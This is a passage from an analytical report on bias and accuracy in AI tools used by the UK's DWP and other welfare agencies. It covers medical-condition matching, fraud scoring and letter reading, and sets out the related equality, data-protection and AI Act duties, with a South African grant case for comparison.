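| Partial amputation of foot | Partial sight | Amputation part only foot |

The new model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which DWP calls an LLM, turns a phrase into a list of 384 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists, and the tool picks the entry whose list is closest to that of the phrase. Because the model doesn't write text, it can't invent a diagnosis or describe a claimant coldly, but it can choose the wrong condition. Its training data include Reddit comments, Yahoo Answers and scientific papers, and it developed from the word embeddings in which researchers first measured prejudice learned from the web.

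DWP tested the new model on 360 conditions that claimants had entered, and it matched 87% of them correctly. The sample is large enough to estimate overall accuracy, although Williamson (2025) argues in *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* that its size casts doubt on the figure. If the sample was representative, the true figure is probably between 83% and 90%, far above 35%. However, a few hours of claims may not represent a whole year, and the sample provides little information about small groups. If, for example, 20 of the 360 claimants had limited English and the model got five of their conditions wrong, the true error rate for such claimants could plausibly be from 11% to 47%.

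DWP now reports an average monthly accuracy of 91.4%, but doesn't explain how it calculates this. If it counts every match that officials leave unchanged as correct, it will count the mistakes they overlooked as correct too. DWP had planned to record a new sample after launch and have staff check the matches, but said this was "still outstanding" because the operational teams seemed content with the tool's accuracy. The teams may be right about average accuracy, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether the tool is accurate for groups they rarely encounter.

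A more accurate tool can also make its reviewers less careful. Officials using the old version had to correct about two matches in three, so they had good reason to check every one. With the new version, they need to correct about one in 12. To illustrate with invented miss rates, suppose officials missed 2% of the old version's mistakes but miss 20% of the new version's. Out of 1,000 claims, they would have left 13 wrong matches on file with the old version (2% of 650) and would leave 17 with the new one (20% of 86). DWP trains staff not to simply accept the match, and an on-screen task reminds them to check it, but DWP has not published how many mistakes they catch.

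DWP completed its equality assessment of the new version on 2 September 2024. According to Anderton's undated slides, that version had been live since 13 February, almost certainly in 2024, because the official record described the tool as in use on 10 February 2025. If so, DWP assessed the effect on different groups more than six months after launch. McElhinney and colleagues say agencies should make this assessment before they build or deploy a system.

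### Does withholding personal details prevent bias?

DWP argues that the risk of bias is low because the model never receives the claimant's name, address or gender. This is partly right, because two people who type the same words will get the same match, whatever their sex or race. That removes the kind of direct discrimination that Törnberg found when language models judged people with different first names.

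People with the same illness don't always type the same words. Someone who learned English as an adult might write "sugar problem" for diabetes, and someone who struggles with spelling might write "diabeatis". If the model handles these phrases less well, it will make more mistakes about people with less education or limited English, even though it has no other information about them.

A claimant's medical condition can also indicate their gender or ethnicity. Endometriosis mainly affects women, and most people in Britain with sickle cell disease are Black. If the model is worse at matching either condition, women or Black claimants respectively will suffer more errors. Hiding the claimant's gender wouldn't prevent this, but comparing error rates by condition would reveal it. Where DWP holds claimants' sex, age and ethnicity, it could also link them to a sample of matches after the model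 has finished, so that the model never receives them.

The effects of a wrong match are uncertain. In Big Issue's *Warning after DWP reveals how it uses AI to make decisions*, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that without human checks, thousands of people could have been wrongly refused under the old version. Officials did check, and there is no published evidence that a wrong match led to a refusal. Mikey Erhardt of Disability Rights UK warns in the same article that training data may contain damaging stereotypes of disabled people. Such stereotypes are a greater danger in a model that writes summaries than in one that picks an entry from a list. The more likely harm from the matching tool is a delay while someone corrects the record.

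### Reading claimants' letters

Anderton describes a generative AI system that DWP uses to read about 22,000 letters a day, typed and handwritten, to find vulnerable claimants sooner. The slides state that DWP has reviewed and approved the system's use of AI, its security and its "model bias", but give no results. The most important figure would be the share of vulnerable people in each group that the system misses.

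DWP did not tell claimants about the system. Williamson cites documents released to the *Guardian* in which DWP decided that claimants "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Claimants who don't know that software sorts the post can't suggest that it misread their letters.

Outsiders have had to press for information about DWP's other tools too. In April 2025, DWP had listed only the medical-matching tool in the government's public register of algorithms. Someone then asked which other tools it intended to list, and DWP refused to say because it would publish the information later. In ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), the Information Commissioner ruled that DWP could not rely on that reason. DWP has since added other records, but Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* (2025) that it now withholds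 some details it used to disclose. DWP has said that too much openness could help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to hide the exact signs of fraud a model uses, but publishing error rates by age or nationality would do little to help them.

### The fraud-scoring model

DWP's best-known model is a scoring model that generates no text. People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, and the model estimates the risk that a request is fraudulent before DWP pays. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes it as a supervised classifier, which means it learned from past cases with known outcomes.

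An internal DWP fairness analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department still had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The public learned of the analysis only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request. Williamson reports that DWP had assessed the model several times since at least July 2023, but had not tested for bias against many marginalised groups or against people with more than one protected characteristic.

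DWP published its own assessment in July 2025. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports "minimal concerns" of discrimination and concludes that it is reasonable to keep using the model. DWP also plans to retrain the model, partly because a closer fit to the risk of fraud could reduce the disparities. The disparities don't prove discrimination, because rates of fraud may differ between groups. But if past investigations were biased, retraining on their results could preserve that bias.

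Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told MPs that the systems have biases and that "you have to [have] bias to catch fraudsters". He is right in the sense that any system that selects cases must treat some differently from others. But it is difficult to show that each difference reflects a real risk and is large enough to justify the extra suspicion. Couling also promised that analysts who don't run the system would oversee the fairness analyses, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. This would be better than having a team assess its own work, although the analysts would still work for DWP.

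The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also examined concerns that DWP's use of machine learning discriminated against certain nationalities. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) records that the IMA sought assurances from DWP and closed the inquiry in August 2026 with no further action. This is mildly reassuring, but weaker evidence than an independent test of the model would be.

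DWP's answers to Parliament can still be hard to interpret. In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Because of the word "directly", the reply does not rule out a model that flags a claim to an official, who then refers it. The reply contained no figures for any group.

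### The live test of November 2026

DWP is now testing a model that chooses which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Like the advances model, it selects cases, so its bias would probably come more from DWP's records than from web text. The reviews check whether people are receiving the right amount and can find overpayments, underpayments or possible fraud, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

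DWP says that staff will make all the decisions. This protects claimants from an automatic loss of benefit, but not from unfair selection. A review can be stressful even if it finds nothing wrong, and the reviewer sees only the claims that the model picked. If the model picks too many disabled people, the burden of reviews would be unequal even if staff decided every case correctly.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could check whether its model selects some groups more often without good reason by also reviewing a random sample of claims and comparing the results. Suppose the model selects disabled people twice as often as others, but reviewers find errors in 20% of disabled people's claims whether the model or chance selected them. Disabled people would then face extra reviews even though the model was no better than chance at identifying errors in their claims. A random sample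 would also show how many underpaid claimants the model misses, which matters because a model built to save money could learn not to select them.

The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) finds that DWP adjusts its approach to the level of risk and tries out new ideas before expanding them, but should apply good practice more consistently. Its record on bias fits that description. DWP published a fairness assessment of its fraud-scoring model and described the medical-matching model in detail, but it did not carry out a planned accuracy check and decided not to tell claimants about the system that reads their letters.

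### The cost for small charities

Few charities could afford to supervise a model as thoroughly as SAFE AI recommends. McElhinney and colleagues cite an industry estimate from May 2025 that one thorough outside assessment takes six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000. A charity with an annual income of £500,000 would spend 20% to 30% of it on one such assessment, money that might otherwise pay for several caseworkers. The charity would also have to repeat some of the work whenever the supplier changed the model.

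Organisations that use the same model can share the cost of assessing it. If ten housing charities use the same model to summarise applications, a £120,000 assessment costs each of them £12,000. They can also combine their data to detect smaller gaps between groups. A charity that makes 300 decisions a year about each of two groups can't detect a three-percentage-point gap in approval rates, but ten such charities together would have 3,000 decisions per group, just over the 2,900 they would need. They would have to record decisions in the same way and protect applicants' identities when combining the data.

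Even with a shared assessment, each charity would need to test a small set of its own files, because a charity that adds its own instructions, works in Tigrinya or helps people leaving prison may get different results from the same model. The combined figures could also hide a problem in one office. If all ten charities approved the same model based on one flawed test, they would all make the same mistakes.

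SAFE AI plans to explore cost sharing in its next phase. Until then, it suggests that agencies with little money combine the supplier's evidence with tests on a sample of their own outputs and a review by another agency or a university. This is much cheaper, but suppliers have an interest in favourable results, so the agency's own tests matter most.

A charity that can't afford even this could keep generative models away from beneficiaries' files and use them only for work such as drafting funding bids. SAFE AI's short record for Tier 1 uses should take less than an hour to complete. But a ban works only if staff follow it. A caseworker with 40 files may paste them into a free chatbot on her phone, and the charity would then have no log, no agreement with the supplier and no way to test what the model wrote.

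## Legal duties and remedies

Most guidance for aid agencies is voluntary, but a public body that treats claimants worse because of their race or sex usually breaks the law, whether or not it uses a model. Newer laws on AI and personal data add duties that apply before anyone suffers a loss. Many of these laws were written for systems that make decisions and are harder to apply to a tool that only summarises a file.

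### Not to discriminate

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids public bodies to discriminate in their services and decisions. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If a council awards a woman less because its model treats women's files differently, the council is responsible, even if it bought the model. The council could try to justify indirect discrimination, but not direct sex discrimination. A clear difference in a matched test is therefore valuable evidence.

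EU equality law has gaps. Directives ban racial discrimination in social protection and sex discrimination in state social security, but the directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation covers only work. The race directive also excludes nationality, which was central to the Dutch childcare benefits affair. National laws often go further.

In the United States, people can still sue a state agency for intentional discrimination. It is much harder to challenge disparate impact, which is roughly what Europeans call indirect discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only the government has been able to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritise such cases,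 and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. Because a model has no intentions, a claimant whose only evidence is an unequal pattern of outputs may have no federal remedy.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

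### Benefits systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services on behalf of a public authority, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits. The Act includes these uses because, according to *Recital 58* on the same site, applicants typically depend on this help and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

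Four articles matter most. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override it and stop it |
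| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained reviewers with authority, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and tell the people affected |
| 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy a system | Assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use |

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before the 2027 date, unless the design changes significantly. An agency that launched a biased tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties applied. Even then, each country decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies.

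### Examining data and testing for bias

Article 10 is easier to apply to a scoring model than to an LLM, because an agency usually can't inspect a commercial LLM's training data. An agency that builds an eligibility tool on an LLM can still become the tool's provider, with a provider's duties. The amended Article 25 requires the original supplier to share documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but suppliers are exempt if they have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An agency should check for such a clause before it builds the tool.

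The European Union added Article 4a in July 2026. It lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that anonymised or artificial data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also can't give other parties access to it, which could prevent charities from pooling case records for a shared test. The article doesn't require deployers to test for bias.

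British public bodies have something close to a duty to test for bias. Under the public sector equality duty, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not relieve the force of its duty. The claimant won on this point without proving that the software was biased. The same reasoning should apply to a public body's use of an LLM whose developer won't disclose its training data.

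### Human oversight and automated decisions

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require reviewers to have the means and authority to disagree with a system's output, but don't specify how many mistakes they should catch. A benefits agency could appoint trained reviewers who still pass on much of the system's bias, as participants in the hiring experiments did.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, with no human involvement, if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly counts. However, national law can authorise automated decisions, including those about welfare, if it includes suitable safeguards.

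Having someone click "approve" doesn't exempt an agency's decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An official who must review 60 draft refusals in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, which may be enough to check a one-page claim but not to read a 50-page asylum interview transcript.

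The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). A German credit agency had scored a person's likelihood of repaying a loan, and a lender had then refused the loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, people could lose their protection whenever one organisation produced the score and another acted on it.

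It isn't clear whether this reasoning covers a summary. A score directly indicates how to decide, while a summary may only list facts. But an official who reads "a history of poor engagement" in a summary and never opens the file may rely on the summary as heavily as the lender relied on the score.

The UK has replaced Article 22 with new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make most such decisions if they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and so for many disability claims. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act.

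The Social Security Act 1998 lets the Department for Work and Pensions use computers to make decisions but presumes that an official is responsible for them, according to an article in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers. The article suggests that fully automated decisions with little oversight could breach this requirement.

### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a public body must describe how it will use a system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how it will handle oversight and complaints. It must send the results to the regulator. The European Union now lets public bodies reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. This saves work, but staff could copy a document about privacy and barely consider discrimination. Article 27 does not set a level of unfairness at which a public body must abandon the system.

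In Britain, public bodies should consider equality before they adopt a policy. An equality assessment completed after launch is a weak defence against a legal challenge. DWP seems to have completed its assessment of its medical-matching tool after the tool was launched.

A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum applies when a system's output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision, so an agency could argue that a summary is only background. It doesn't govern state systems, such as Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals.

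Colorado's original law would have required impact assessments from many other organisations. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops this requirement.

### Informing people and explaining decisions

Once Article 26 applies, deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists with a decision about them. Under Article 86, people can also ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so claimants may struggle to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

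A claimant can use privacy law to ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her, including facts about her in a model's summary, and to have mistakes corrected. If a decision is solely automated, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this explanation must show how the organisation used the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that a summary exists. In asylum cases, the Home Office can withhold some data under an exemption for immigration control.

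British benefit claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal against, as the article in Counsel notes. A letter may explain that a woman failed to show she needs help washing, without mentioning that the official learned about her needs from a summary.

Colorado's new law keeps duties on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

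### Challenging a decision

For most claimants, an ordinary appeal is the best remedy. A British benefits tribunal can look at the evidence afresh and award the money itself, so the claimant only has to show that she qualifies. She doesn't need to prove that a model was biased, or even know that the Department for Work and Pensions used one. But the tribunal corrects only her case, and the model could make the same mistake about other claimants, who might not appeal.

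A discrimination claim or a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, can force an agency to change or stop using a system. Both take more time and legal help than an appeal. People can also complain to a data protection regulator, which is free but provides no income while they wait.

The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. This lets recipients keep their income until the hearing, but it doesn't help new applicants in the same way, since they have no payments to keep.

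### The South African grant case

A South African court struck down automated checks on applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant without finding a fault in a model. The grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with almost no income. The software, which did not use a generative model, looked for applicants' names in government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and checked how much money had entered their bank accounts.

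The database check and the bank check both made obvious mistakes. The databases were out of date, so people could appear to have support that had already ended. The bank check counted every deposit as income, so a woman whose sister sent her R700 for a nephew's school shoes would exceed the R624 monthly limit and lose the grant. People could apply only online and could not submit new evidence on appeal.

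In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (January 2025), Judge Twala found that the "fully automated" bank check was unfair and breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security. He also ruled against the database checks, the online-only applications and the ban on new evidence. He relied on sworn statements from people who had been refused, the agency's own description of the bank check as a blunt instrument, and both sides' agreement that the databases were unreliable.

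According to the judgment, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month when the government tightened the rules in April 2022. The cause was a drop in applications, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, while the share approved stayed at about 69%. Online-only applications may have deterred some people, but the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so the figures are uncertain evidence for campaigners' claim that the automated process excluded millions of people.

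The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. At the hearing, the applicants said that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The government warned that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). As of 25 November, the court had not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

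The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need careful monitoring. A case against an LLM would be harder to win than one against a system that treated every deposit as income, because a lawyer would have no such rule to quote.

### Summaries and other assisting tools

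Whether the law covers a summary depends on how each rule defines the link between a tool and a decision:

| Rule | What brings a tool within it | Would it cover a summary that an official reads before deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, benefits | It is intended to evaluate eligibility, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim help | Uncertain |
| AI Act, asylum | It is intended to assist officials who examine claims | More likely, but exemptions exist |
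| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is based solely on automated processing | Only if the official relies on it very heavily |
| UK data law | The decision has no meaningful human involvement | Only if the official's review is empty |
| US federal memorandum | The output is a principal basis for the decision | Probably not if the official also reads the file |
| Colorado | The tool materially influences the decision | Possibly |

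The AI Act also exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. Its examples of preparatory work include text processing and translating initial documents, so a supplier could argue that a summarising tool is exempt. The exemption doesn't apply if the tool profiles people, which means evaluating personal characteristics such as their health or reliability. A tool that describes someone as unreliable might be profiling them, but one that only lists dates probably isn't.

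Suppliers judge for themselves whether a tool qualifies for the exemption. They must document their reasons and register the tool, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. However, the European Union has simplified the public register, and suppliers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons in it, so claimants and charities will find it harder to spot a doubtful exemption.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should make the boundary clearer. In one of its examples, a system that only recommends who should assess an application falls outside the benefits category because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. This makes sense if every team works equally well. But if the system tends to send applications in poor English to the slowest team, those applicants could wait months longer before anyone assesses them.

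Colorado's test seems better suited to tools that assist decision-makers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions. A claimant would still need evidence that the tool's summary had changed the outcome.

### Proving bias

A claimant usually sees only her own decision. If a council's model omitted a diagnosis from 8% of women's summaries and 4% of men's, an advice charity with 25 files from each group would expect to find two omissions among the women's files and one among the men's, too few to prove a difference. The council has thousands of summaries and could detect the difference, but it may never have looked.

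Under equality law in Britain and the EU, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that it did not discriminate. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice applied this principle to a pay system that workers could not understand. Once female workers showed that they earned less than men on average, their employer had to prove that the system was fair. A court could treat an unexplained model in the same way, but claimants would still need data showing that their group fared worse on average.

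In September 2025, a public register compiled by the Public Law Project listed nine automated tools in British welfare administration, according to an article in Counsel. The charity rated six of them as having low transparency and none as having high transparency.

Claimants may do better to challenge an agency's failure to check for bias. This approach succeeded in *Bridges*, and it requires evidence of what the agency did, not of how the model treats different groups. However, a successful challenge may lead only to a better assessment, after which the agency could continue to use the same model. In the EU, equality bodies can also obtain documents about AI systems through the AI Act's regulators, which could help uncover patterns that no individual can see.

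### Aid agencies

National courts generally can't hear claims against UN agencies, because treaties give those agencies legal immunity. A refugee who loses food aid because of a UN agency's model has to rely on the agency's internal complaints process. The agency may have good rules on data and fairness, but it also decides whether it has followed them.

Ordinary charities don't have this immunity. A charity based in the EU must follow the GDPR even when it helps people in Kenya. But the AI Act's benefits category covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, so a charity that distributes its own donations may fall outside it. Two families could go through the same assessment with the same model, but only the family applying to a public authority would have the protection of Articles 26 and 27.

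### Do heavy duties delay useful tools?

The European Union justified its postponement by saying that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Concerns about overregulation also contributed to the changes in Colorado. These concerns are reasonable in public services, where slow decisions also harm people and a year of paperwork could prolong their wait. Small charities might give up on useful tools.

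These arguments are much stronger for some duties than for others. Providers may reasonably need a technical standard before they can know whether they have examined their data properly under Article 10. An agency can tell claimants that it uses a model, keep logs and give reviewers authority to disagree with the model without such a standard. The EU postponed all these duties, including those that agencies could have met easily in 2026.

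Weak checks can also waste more time than they save. Michigan's fraud system worked quickly, but some of the people it wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for compensation. A better way to reduce the burden would be to match the duties to the possible harm, as SAFE AI's tiers do. Organisations should test a tool that summarises asylum interviews before they launch it, even if an official makes every decision.
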